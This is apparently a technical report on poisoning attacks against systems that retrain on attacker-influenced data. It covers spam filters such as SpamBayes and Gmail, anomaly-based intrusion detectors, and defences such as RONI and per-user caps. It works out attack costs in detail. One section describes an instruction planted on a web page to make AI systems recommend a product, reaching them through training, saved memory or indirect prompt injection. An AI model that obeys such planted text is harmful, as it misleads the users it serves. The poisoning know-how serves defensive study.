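# Poisoning attacks on systems that learn from data their attackers help write

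## How attackers get to write a defender's training data

A learning spam filter is trained on past mail, some of which came from spammers. An office might run one filter for all its staff, collect every message they receive, with each labeled as spam or not spam, and retrain the filter on the whole collection once a week. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) starts from roughly this arrangement. Spammers can add to the training data without breaking into the system, because the filter trains on the mail they already send.

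This gives the spammer two ways to attack. Evasion means crafting an input that an already trained system gets wrong, without changing the system. Poisoning means adding or altering data that a system will learn from, to change its later behaviour. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that most of the known attacks on deployed spam filters were evasion. Poisoning can reach further because it may change how the filter treats mail that the attacker never touched, including mail between other people.

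The same loop exists outside email. Intrusion detectors, which watch networks for break-ins, learn from live traffic, and antivirus products learn from files that strangers submit. Some chatbots learn from users' ratings, and language models learn from web pages that anyone can publish.

### Why defenders keep retraining

The data a system receives changes over time, which is called drift, and this forces its owners to retrain it. Drift therefore makes it impractical to protect a system by training it only once, on data from trusted people. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026), a study of phishing mail, describes drift with two probabilities. P(x) is how often inputs with features x turn up, and P(y|x) is the chance that an input with those features has label y. A new style of fake invoice changes P(x). If a phrase that only spammers used starts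 appearing in genuine newsletters, P(y|x) changes, and the old rule for that phrase is now wrong.

In security, much of the change in data is deliberate. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that malware writers alter their code partly to add functions and partly to escape detection. They found that malware classifiers trained only once were much less accurate than those retrained regularly. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) reports a similar problem with text-message spam, where baseline detectors lost a lot of accuracy on the latest messages. A model that is never retrained would also give attackers a fixed target to study, which is why Huang and colleagues count retraining itself as a possible defence.

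Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the training data and the data the system later receives come from the same distribution. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) argue that attackers can easily break this assumption if they control some of the training data or some of the later data. They treat learning when the assumption fails as the central problem of the field. Retraining corrects the mismatch caused by drift, but it also gives the attacker another chance to create one.

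### From an arriving item to a released model

A message that reaches someone's inbox must go through several steps before it can change the filter's behaviour, and the attacker has much more influence over some steps than others.

Attackers have the most control over data when it arrives, because they write the items themselves. Antivirus companies take in files from many outside sources, and in 2013 somebody exploited this to feed crafted samples to Microsoft's antivirus automation. But attackers' control is limited even at this stage. A spammer writes the body of a message but cannot fully determine its route, its arrival time or the information that mail relays add on the way. A malicious program still has to run. On a network link, the attacker's packets mix with everyone else's, so the attacker only partly determines the total volume that a monitor records.

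The defender's system then accepts or rejects the item as training material. An office that trains on all its mail accepts everything. One that trains only on the filter's mistakes accepts less, though Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to write messages that fool the current filter, and so get accepted, and still do the damage. Malware teams have to be selective because expert labelling is slow and expensive. According to *Trident* (2026), they often choose the samples that look least like the data the classifier was trained on. An attacker who made a file look novel could presumably improve its chances of selection. Huang and colleagues note that the previous model usually selects or labels some of the data for the next one, so a small distortion in one round can help a larger one through in the next.

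Many attackers cannot control how their items are labelled. The owner of a private mailbox has no reason to mislabel mail on purpose, and tricking that person into marking an advertisement as good mail is hard, though getting them to mark a garbled but legitimate message as spam is easier. On free webmail, however, attackers can open accounts and label messages themselves. For malware, the label often comes from antivirus engines that examine whatever people submit. A clean-label attack is poisoning in which the attacker supplies the items but does not control their labels. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, use the term somewhat more narrowly, for slight changes to an item that leave its meaning and proper label intact. True labels for malware also typically arrive after a significant delay (*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based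 Classifier Representations*, 2026), so the defender must choose between provisional labels and older data.

Next comes weight, or how much each item counts. A common recipe picks the model f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where the sum runs over all training items, ℓ measures how wrong f is on an item, ρ measures how complicated f is, and λ sets the price of complication. The attacker's items simply add terms to the sum. In this plain form every item has the same weight, but that does not give every item the same influence. A filter that scores words has seen common words many times and rare ones hardly at all, so a few messages can move a rare word's score a long way.

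The defender also decides how much weight to give old data relative to new. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that draws a sphere around normal data and keeps all past data. The number of items an attacker needs to move the sphere grows exponentially with the distance, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

An attacker has to get items into the collection before the filter retrains, then launch the campaign those items prepare for afterward. A fixed weekly schedule makes this timing easier. Some defenders save computing by retraining only when a statistical test detects drift. An attacker could in principle trigger such a test with a burst of unusual items, but would need some knowledge of the test to time a campaign that way.

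Before release, a careful defender checks the new model on data held back from training. Standard accuracy figures usually reveal poisoning that makes a model worse overall. However, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) explains that poisoning aimed at one input barely changes those figures. Teams also commonly split a single collection into training and test sets, so the test set may contain some of the attacker's items. After release, the attacker can study the new model and adjust. Malware developers already do something like this when they submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

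### Adding data and editing data

Most of the attacks above assume that the attacker can add some items to the training data but cannot edit the rest. Nelson and colleagues named this the contamination assumption. For spam, they also assumed that the attacker writes message bodies but not headers, and that the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam. They expected that an attacker whose messages entered training as good mail could do more.

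The assumption separates permission to edit from permission to append, which ordinary access control tends to treat very differently. Edit permission lets someone change or delete items that other people wrote, or alter their labels. A company can restrict it to a few trusted employees, as Cinà and colleagues recommend. Permission to append is much harder to withdraw, because a useful mail server has to accept messages from strangers and an antivirus company has to accept unfamiliar files to see new malware. Restricting edits therefore leaves attackers their main route, which is to submit new items.

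The attacker's data is harder to separate from everyone else's when the system learns from totals. Huang and colleagues distinguish an insertion model, where the attacker can freely craft a limited number of items, from an alteration model, where the attacker can change any or all data points but only by a limited amount. Spam fits the insertion model. Network volume fits the alteration model because each data point is the total traffic in one slice of time, so an attacker who can only add packets still changes measurements that include other people's traffic. It is natural to measure what an attack requires by the number of items in the insertion model and by the size of the change in the alteration model.

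The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker wrote. It depends on whether the unit is the item or the token (a word or piece of a word), because items can differ greatly in length. In the attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, the attacker's 2% of the messages could contain more than six times as many tokens as the entire original collection. The threshold for a low rate also varies. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as small, but 10% of the public web would be an enormous amount of text.

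Theory gives one reason to worry about rates far below that. Barreno and colleagues cite a bound that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. Suppose a learner has to end up wrong on no more than a share ε of new items, and an attacker has free control over a share β of the training examples. In general the attacker can prevent the learner from succeeding once

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. This is a worst-case result that assumes an attacker with arbitrary control, and not every learning system fits its model. Still, it suggests that a system that must reach very low error can tolerate little hostile data.

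### Three questions about an attack

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed classifying attacks on learning systems along three axes, each with two ends. They extended this classification in a 2010 paper.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes what the system learns, so it is poisoning in the terms used above. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends innocent mail containing "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two lines are identical to a filter that looks at single words and ignores their order. Once the filter has learned the innocent version as good mail, the advertisement is more likely to get through. An exploratory attack does not affect training. For example, the spammer might replace common spam words with rarer synonyms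 and send the result to the existing filter. Exploratory attacks include evasion and probing a system to find out how it behaves.

The next axis, security violation, is the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack aims at false negatives, bad items that the system passes as good, as when the watch advertisement lands in the inbox. An availability attack usually aims at false positives, good items that the system flags as bad. For example, the spammer fills messages with everyday words, and the filter learns those words as signs of spam and begins to discard ordinary correspondence. The owner may then switch the filter off, which also lets advertisements into the inbox.

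The last axis is specificity. In a targeted attack, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client might send the client spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. An indiscriminate attack would try to block much of the client's legitimate mail, whoever sent it. Barreno and colleagues describe each axis, and this one especially, as a spectrum.

The axes are independent, which gives at least eight classes of attack, some more interesting than others. In an exploratory availability attack on email, for example, an attacker might forge the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam run, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack doesn't affect training. The paper suggests that attackers who cannot influence learning have better ways to cause such trouble than through the learning component.

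Backdoors came to prominence later and fit the scheme a little awkwardly. A backdoor is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. A spam filter with a backdoor might sort mail correctly but pass any message with a certain footer. This is a causative integrity attack, but its specificity is hard to classify because the trigger is narrow, yet the attacker can attach it to any message. The attacker must also act twice, first to plant the pattern in the training data and later to present it to the trained system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature on predictive systems that need control of both training and test data.

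### Trained in, stored, or only read

The 2006 scheme assumed a system that learns during training and then applies what it learned. Assistants built on language models also act on text they read while working, and some save notes for later use. People now use "poisoning" for attacks through training data, text read during a task, and saved notes, which obscures differences in how long the attacker's text keeps working and what it takes to undo its effects.

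Suppose someone plants an instruction on a web page for any AI system to recommend a certain product. If a developer collects the page for training, the instruction may slightly change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This is poisoning, as in the spam example. Deleting the page afterwards does not undo the change, so the developer may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one.

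An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with tools, might instead read the page and save the recommendation to its memory. Its weights stay the same, but it will still encounter the saved note in later sessions, perhaps long after the page has gone, until someone finds and deletes it. Retrieval systems, in which a model looks things up in a separate store of documents, are similar in that their knowledge can be changed without retraining, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

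The model may instead read the page for a single task and retain nothing. If it follows the planted sentence, that is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection indirect when the text is in an outside source, such as a web page, and direct when the attacker is the system's own user. In their account, poisoning requires control over training data, while indirect injection requires control over a resource that the system consults at run time. The injected text stops affecting the model once it leaves the working context, but this does not undo actions the model has already taken, such as sending an email.

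The same text can move from one of these forms to another. For example, an injected instruction may cause an agent to save a note that remains after the agent leaves the page. If the developer later trains on records of the agent's sessions, that text can influence the model's weights.

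## Spam filters trained on spammers' mail and votes

SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked in 2008, learns by counting words. People had downloaded it more than 700,000 times by then. Two other free filters, BogoFilter and SpamAssassin, used much the same learning method, although SpamAssassin combined it with other tests. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so we can see exactly what an attacker's message changes.

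### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (a sign of good mail) and 1 (a sign of spam). The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The H stands for "ham", slang for legitimate mail. The formula divides the share of spam that contains the word by the sum of that share and the matching share for legitimate mail. A word equally common in spam and legitimate mail scores 0.5. Repeating a word within one message does not change its score.

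Raw scores are unreliable for words that have turned up only once or twice. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score toward a prior x, the score it assumes for a word it knows nothing about:

f(w) = s/(s + N(w)) · x + N(w)/(s + N(w)) · P(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the prior gets. If s were 1, a word found in one message would score halfway between the prior and its raw score, while the prior would hardly affect the score of a word found in a hundred.

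To judge a new message, SpamBayes picks up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines them with a statistical test devised by Ronald Fisher:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, with H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

The sum runs over the n chosen tokens, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S is the same as H except that 1 − f(w) replaces f(w). When the tokens lean toward spam, H is near 1 and S is near 0, so I is near 1. When they lean toward good mail, the values of H and S reverse and I is near 0. Strong evidence on both sides puts both H and S near 0, so I is near 0.5.

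By default, SpamBayes labels a message good if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues treat a good message marked unsure as nearly as bad as one marked spam, because people have to look for it.

### Why extra words only help the attacker

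Both attacks are availability attacks of the kind described earlier. A dictionary attack fills messages with a whole dictionary, while a focused attack uses words that the attacker expects in one email, such as a rival's bid.

Nelson and colleagues describe these two attacks as solutions to the same problem. The attacker sends a message, the victim trains on it, and then the next legitimate email arrives. The attacker has some idea of how likely each word is to appear in that email and wants to maximize the email's expected spam score. SpamBayes scores each word from its own counts, so adding a word to the attack message does not change any other word's score. Raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email that contains it. An extra word therefore either raises the expected score or leaves it unchanged.

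An attacker who knows nothing about the next email should therefore include every possible word, while one who knows its exact text can do just as well with a much shorter message containing only the words in that email.

Suppose an office has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 100 messages that all enter training as spam. A small supplier's name appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam, so its raw score is 0. After the attack, 100 of the 5,100 spam messages contain it, and the score becomes

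5,000 × 100 / (5,000 × 100 + 5,100 × 20) ≈ 0.83

The spam score of a more common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, rises only from about 0.09 to 0.23, so the word still counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after 100 attack messages | Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 |
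|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1.00 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.83 | about 20 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 500 |

An attacker can easily change a rare word's score because they only have to outweigh the few messages that already contain it. Smoothing doesn't help much, because it protects against small samples and the attacker's messages make the sample larger. With s = 1 and a prior of 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the supplier's name would still score about 0.83 after the attack.

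The attack most affects words that were absent from the filter's training mail. Before the attack, a new customer's surname gets the prior score, and SpamBayes ignores it if the prior is near 0.5. Afterwards, the filter treats the surname as strong evidence of spam. Ordinary mail contains many surnames, place names and product codes that are individually rare, so an attacker can do a lot of damage without much changing the scores of common words.

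Words that the attacker leaves out get slightly lower scores, because the total amount of spam has grown. The common word in the example would fall from 0.091 to 0.089 if the attack messages didn't contain it. Nelson and colleagues saw the same pattern in real emails. Scores usually rose a lot for words in the attack and fell a little for the rest, so an attacker can guess many words wrongly and still succeed.

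### What the experiments found

The researchers tested both attacks on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam messages. It is based on email from the energy company Enron that became public through a court case. For the dictionary attack, they drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, trained filters with and without attack messages, and compared the filters on mail held back from training.

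The attack messages used one of three word lists. One simulated an ideal attacker who includes every possible token, one was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words, and one held the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training data, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The ideal attack soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

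The 1% figure understates the attack because the attack messages were so long. As mentioned earlier, when the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about six times as many tokens as the ordinary mail. This implies that an ordinary message had fewer than 300 tokens and an attack message more than 300 times as many. Counted in tokens, the poisoning rate was about 86%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and agreed that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect, but they thought the number of messages was more visible. That is doubtful for an email of 90,000 different words, which a mail system could refuse to learn from on size alone.

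Justin Mason, who had co-written a 2004 report on a similar attack, raised the same issue in a post to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008). He suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 300, a dictionary attacker would need to send 30,000 messages to get each of 90,000 words into 100 messages. Mason also said he had not seen spammers use these attacks in the four years since the earlier report.

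The focused attack avoids the size problem, but the attacker has to guess what the target email will say. Nelson and colleagues simulated this by letting the attacker guess each word of a randomly chosen legitimate email with a fixed probability. They used 5,000-message inboxes, 20 targets and 300 attack messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, and a well-informed one could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who guessed half the words but used only 100 attack messages succeeded 32% of the time. The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the size of the larger attack is unclear.

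*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, reports much stronger results from a rerun of the experiment. An attacker who knew half the words changed the verdict on every target, and 75% of the targets were classified as spam. With 100 attack messages, the success rate was nearly 100% instead of 32%. The difference may be because Barreno made sure in the rerun that the headers copied from real spam matched the format of the attack text. A mismatch in the earlier experiment could have stopped SpamBayes from reading some of the attacker's words, but this is a guess.

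The focused attack also worked on a different filter with a more realistic target. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, tried to suppress emails from Helios, an online voting system that sends voters their passwords by email. Helios writes these emails from templates, so an attacker can guess what they say without inside information. The researchers made 50 attack messages of 115 words each, alternating words from real Helios emails with typical spam words. They trained BogoFilter on the attack messages one at a time, checking after each one how it scored 12 genuine emails from four made-up elections.

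In some cases, fewer than 50 attack messages made BogoFilter score a genuine election email from the Helios voting system above its 99% spam threshold, even when the filter had been trained on the full Enron collection. Voters who never saw the email could not vote, and Helios would not follow up. The experiment assumed that the victim marks every attack message as spam, which is plausible because the messages read like spam. BogoFilter also has an automatic update setting that trains the filter on its own classifications, so it could train on some attack messages without anyone marking them.

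The word "reverse" in the title distinguishes this attack from what spam researchers often call Bayesian poisoning, which is padding spam with innocent words to get it past a filter and is called evasion in this report. Jonker and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Lowd and Meek that about 150 well-chosen words get the average spam message through, and that frequent retraining works well against this. But a user who retrains the filter whenever spam gets through also helps the reverse attack.

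### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures each message's effect on the filter before admitting it to the training data. The defender trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the candidate if it makes the filter significantly worse on average.

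In the first test, RONI rejected every dictionary attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each kind of attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The gap is clear but not huge, and the test was small.

In a later, larger test by the same researchers, RONI again caught all the dictionary messages but also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. Training took roughly a hundred times as long, although the researchers had not tried to make the code fast. They also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a filter needs to learn from when spam is changing.

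RONI is much weaker against focused attacks because the email that the attacker wants to block hasn't arrived yet. If none of the 50 test messages resembles it, the damage doesn't show up. In the larger test, RONI removed only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. RONI also tests messages one at a time, so an attacker might be able to spread the harm across many messages that each do little. It also needs a starting collection that is mostly clean, since otherwise the attacker's own messages would be part of the test.

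Their other defence leaves the attack messages in and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as good mail, so spam may still score higher than good mail even when both score too high. The defender trains a filter on half the data, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + good mail scoring above t)

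Here g(t) is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of t. The lower threshold is the score where g equals 0.05, and the upper threshold is the score where it equals 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, the filter never marked good mail as spam during the dictionary attacks and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the inbox. People would no longer lose good mail to the spam folder, but they would have to sort the spam by hand, so the attacker would still get much of what they wanted.

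### When spammers vote

In all these experiments, the filter was trained on the attacker's messages labeled as spam. On webmail, attackers can also supply the labels by pressing "spam" or "not spam".

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, a practice the researchers call vote gaming. The votes made spam look legitimate, so the spammers' machines could keep sending for longer. By grouping accounts that behaved alike, the researchers identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

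This is an integrity attack, and in SpamBayes it would reverse the earlier calculation by lowering a word's spam score. A brand name seen in 20 spam messages and no legitimate ones starts with a raw score of 1. If the attacker could get 100 messages containing the name into the training data as legitimate mail, the score would fall to about 0.17.

Gmail has faced the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), a Google security researcher, writes in the overview *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that spammers were willing to attack the training of a major filter, which Mason had not seen in 2008. But they changed the labels on their own spam rather than sending dictionaries.

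Bursztein did not say whether any of the attempts worked. The overview has no figures for how many accounts took part, how much the filter's verdicts changed or how much extra spam reached inboxes, and Google does not appear to have published them since. The four visible attempts are also weak evidence about slower ones, which would be harder to distinguish from normal voting. Results from SpamBayes do not apply directly to Gmail, which combined a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other techniques that Bursztein kept secret.

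Bursztein recommends three countermeasures:

- **Limit each contributor.** No small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. The defender can cap how many examples each user contributes, or give each further report from the same user less weight.
- **Compare the new model with the old one.** The defender can run both on the same traffic without acting on the new model's verdicts, try the new one on a fraction of users, or test it on past data. A large unexplained change is a reason to hold the release.
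- **Keep a fixed test set.** The new model must correctly classify a curated collection of attacks and normal content before release.

A cap on each user works well against a few very active accounts. It works less well against someone who controls a great many accounts, and the 1.1 million accounts in the 2011 study suggest that some spammers may do so. The cap still forces them to get more accounts, which costs money. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and addresses are a major reason why criminals trade in both.

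Comparing each new model with the last one should reveal a sudden shift, but a patient attacker could try to keep each change small enough to pass. The fixed test set offers some protection against that as long as it stays the same, because every new model has to meet the same standard instead of only resembling its predecessor. It also takes far less computation than RONI, because the defender tests one finished model instead of every message. It would probably catch a dictionary attack, but like RONI, it would miss a focused attack on an email unlike anything in the set. The defender also has to update the set as mail changes, using labels that attackers cannot influence.

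Google's later announcements are mostly about catching more spam. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that a new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. When Gmail flags a risky message, another model checks hundreds of signals and chooses which protections to apply. Reviewing more reports could make false ones easier to spot, but Wen does not mention "not spam" votes or attempts to skew the filter. TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail* describes RETVec, a defence against evasion that compares how characters look, so that spammers gain less from disguising words. Google credits it with improving spam detection by 38% and cutting false positives by nearly 20%.

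### Reports against legitimate senders

People can also use reports to get a system to punish someone else's legitimate content, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google to eliminate a competitor. Some attackers want revenge or are trying to hide what they did. This is poisoning if the system learns from such reports, but the attacker gets a similar result without changing any model if the system only counts them.

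Bursztein therefore advises defenders to check whether reports look genuine and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty. Defenders also cannot safely assume that whoever benefits from fake activity arranged it. Bursztein had seen many cases of attackers promoting legitimate content, either to hide what they were doing or to get innocent people penalised.

Jonker and colleagues suggest whitelisting as one way to protect important mail. If voters add the election's address to a list of approved senders, the filter lets its messages through regardless of how their words score. Google has since announced a similar measure for political campaigns. Horne (2026) reports in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* that the Gmail Verified Sender Program would let qualifying US political committees bypass the usual spam filtering from 8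 September 2026. They must meet verification and security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%.

This should make it harder to block a campaign's email by poisoning what the filter learns about the words in it. But if the spam rate is based on users' reports, opponents could join a campaign's mailing list and report whatever it sends. Three reports per thousand messages would be enough to reach the limit, unless Google discounts reports that look coordinated.

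## Intrusion detectors trained on live network traffic

Many intrusion detectors learn from unlabelled traffic, unlike spam filters, which learn from mail that someone, possibly a spammer, has labelled. An anomaly detector learns what traffic normally looks like and flags whatever looks different, so it can catch new attacks. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector has to keep retraining on recent traffic, and it usually treats anything that didn't raise an alarm as normal. An attacker can therefore send slightly unusual traffic, wait for the detector to learn it as normal, and then send something slightly more unusual.

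### Dragging the average

The simplest anomaly detector turns each request into a list of numbers, such as how often each short string of characters occurs in it, and treats the list as a point in space. It calculates the average c of past points and flags a new point x if

‖x − c‖ > r

where ‖x − c‖ is the distance between x and c. Normal traffic is then a ball of radius r around the average. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what it costs to poison this detector. In their version, the detector adds every point it accepts to the average, discards every point it flags, and never changes r.

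Suppose an attacker has an exploit, a request that takes over a vulnerable server, and it lies outside the ball. If the attacker sends it straight away, it raises an alarm and the detector doesn't learn from it. So the attacker first sends harmless requests that lie just inside the boundary, on the straight line from the centre to the exploit. The detector accepts each one, which moves the centre, and the ball with it, a little toward the exploit. The next harmless request can then lie a little further out. Eventually the ball covers the exploit.

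Let D be the distance, in radii, that the centre has moved toward an exploit. The exploit gets through if it started no more than D radii outside the boundary.

Consider first a detector that remembers everything and starts with n points. When the k-th attack point arrives, the detector holds n + k points, so the new one has a weight of 1/(n + k). It lies one radius from the centre and therefore moves the centre by 1/(n + k) radii. After i attack points the total is

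D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the attacker's cost:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

For large n the sum is very close to the logarithm, so this is also roughly how many points the attacker needs.

Now suppose the detector keeps a fixed window of n points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new point gets a weight of 1/n and the old average keeps the rest. Every attack point then moves the centre by 1/n radii, however many came before it, so D = i/n and the cost is

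i = nD

The difference is that a growing memory makes each attack point count for less than the last one. With n = 1,000, the costs are:

| Distance the centre must move | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

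At five radii, complete memory forces the attacker to inject almost 30 times as many points. The first row is the realistic case, because when Kloft and Laskov measured 20 real exploits against recorded web traffic, the furthest lay only about 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that distance, complete memory increases the number of points needed by less than 10%, and it still makes the detector slower to adapt.

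Changing which old point the detector drops doesn't help much either. Dropping a random one gives the same result on average. When the detector dropped the point nearest to the new arrival, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points in simulations, even though the attacker's points should replace each other under this rule. When the data had many dimensions, the centre moved faster than with the simple window. Against real web requests, with a window of 250, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the points, which is at most 88 requests.

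### When other people's traffic pulls back

All these figures for the attacker's effort assume that the attacker sends everything the detector receives. On a working network, legitimate traffic keeps pulling the centre back to where it started.

Suppose that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ν. An attack point moves the centre 1/n radii toward the exploit. A legitimate point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the current centre back by D/n. The expected movement per arrival is therefore

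(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

This is positive at first and shrinks as D grows. It reaches zero when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most a ninth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to one radius with half the traffic and two radii with two thirds. The attacker gets near the limit fairly quickly, though. With a window of 1,000 and 20% of the traffic, the centre should move half the maximum distance after about 870 arrivals, about 170 of them the attacker's.

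This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential cost, since no amount of patience overcomes it. (The sentence in the paper that draws this conclusion prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the experiments use the right one.) It holds under these conditions:

- The detector starts from clean data and uses the simple window described above.
- Legitimate points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Its average is the starting centre, and all its points lie within one radius of that centre.
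- Attack points arrive at random, at the fixed rate ν, and always lie within one radius of the current centre.
- The detector accepts every legitimate point, even after the centre has moved.

The limit also applies to the expected position of the centre. Single runs scatter around it, though less so when the window is large.

The assumption that legitimate traffic has a fixed distribution is awkward, because a defender uses a window when that traffic changes. If ordinary traffic drifted toward the exploit, the attacker would presumably need a smaller share of the traffic. The attacker's share can also vary a lot on one network. Someone who sends 2% of a web server's requests during the day might send most of its requests at four in the morning.

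The last condition is false once an attack gets going, as Kloft and Laskov recognised. When the ball moves, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags and discards them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attacker's share of the accepted points goes up. The researchers therefore added a second constraint, a cap α on false positives. If the detector rejects more than a share α of legitimate points, the defender stops the learning and restores a safe earlier state. The expected displacement is then at most

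(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α = 0, this equals the old limit. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, a cap of 1% raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii. The proof also assumes that legitimate traffic is symmetric around the centre along the direction of the attack.

The researchers tested this on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, using exploits from the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit. The formula predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In simulations, the attack using the exploit furthest from normal traffic failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, while the attack using the nearest failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The theory therefore fits this data very well, despite its assumptions. A false-positive cap of 0.5% was loose enough not to interrupt normal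 operation.

Reaching 15% would be expensive and conspicuous on a popular site but trivial on an internal service that gets a few hundred requests a day. To enforce the cap, somebody also has to find out which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until the defender has a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. An attacker might also push that rate over the cap on purpose, so that the detector stops learning and becomes outdated.

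Another defence is to train many small models on different slices of the data and discard anything that any of them flags as abnormal. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows these models can still poison the next model with points that they all classify as normal.

### Junk traffic on a backbone network

Other detectors monitor only the total volume of traffic on network links. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector of this type, using data from Abilene, the backbone of the American research network Internet2.

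Abilene had 12 sites where traffic entered and left. The traffic from one entry site to one exit site is a flow, and a flow usually crosses several links. The detector's input is the total volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, not the volume of each flow. It is meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. On a busy backbone link, even a large flood can be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

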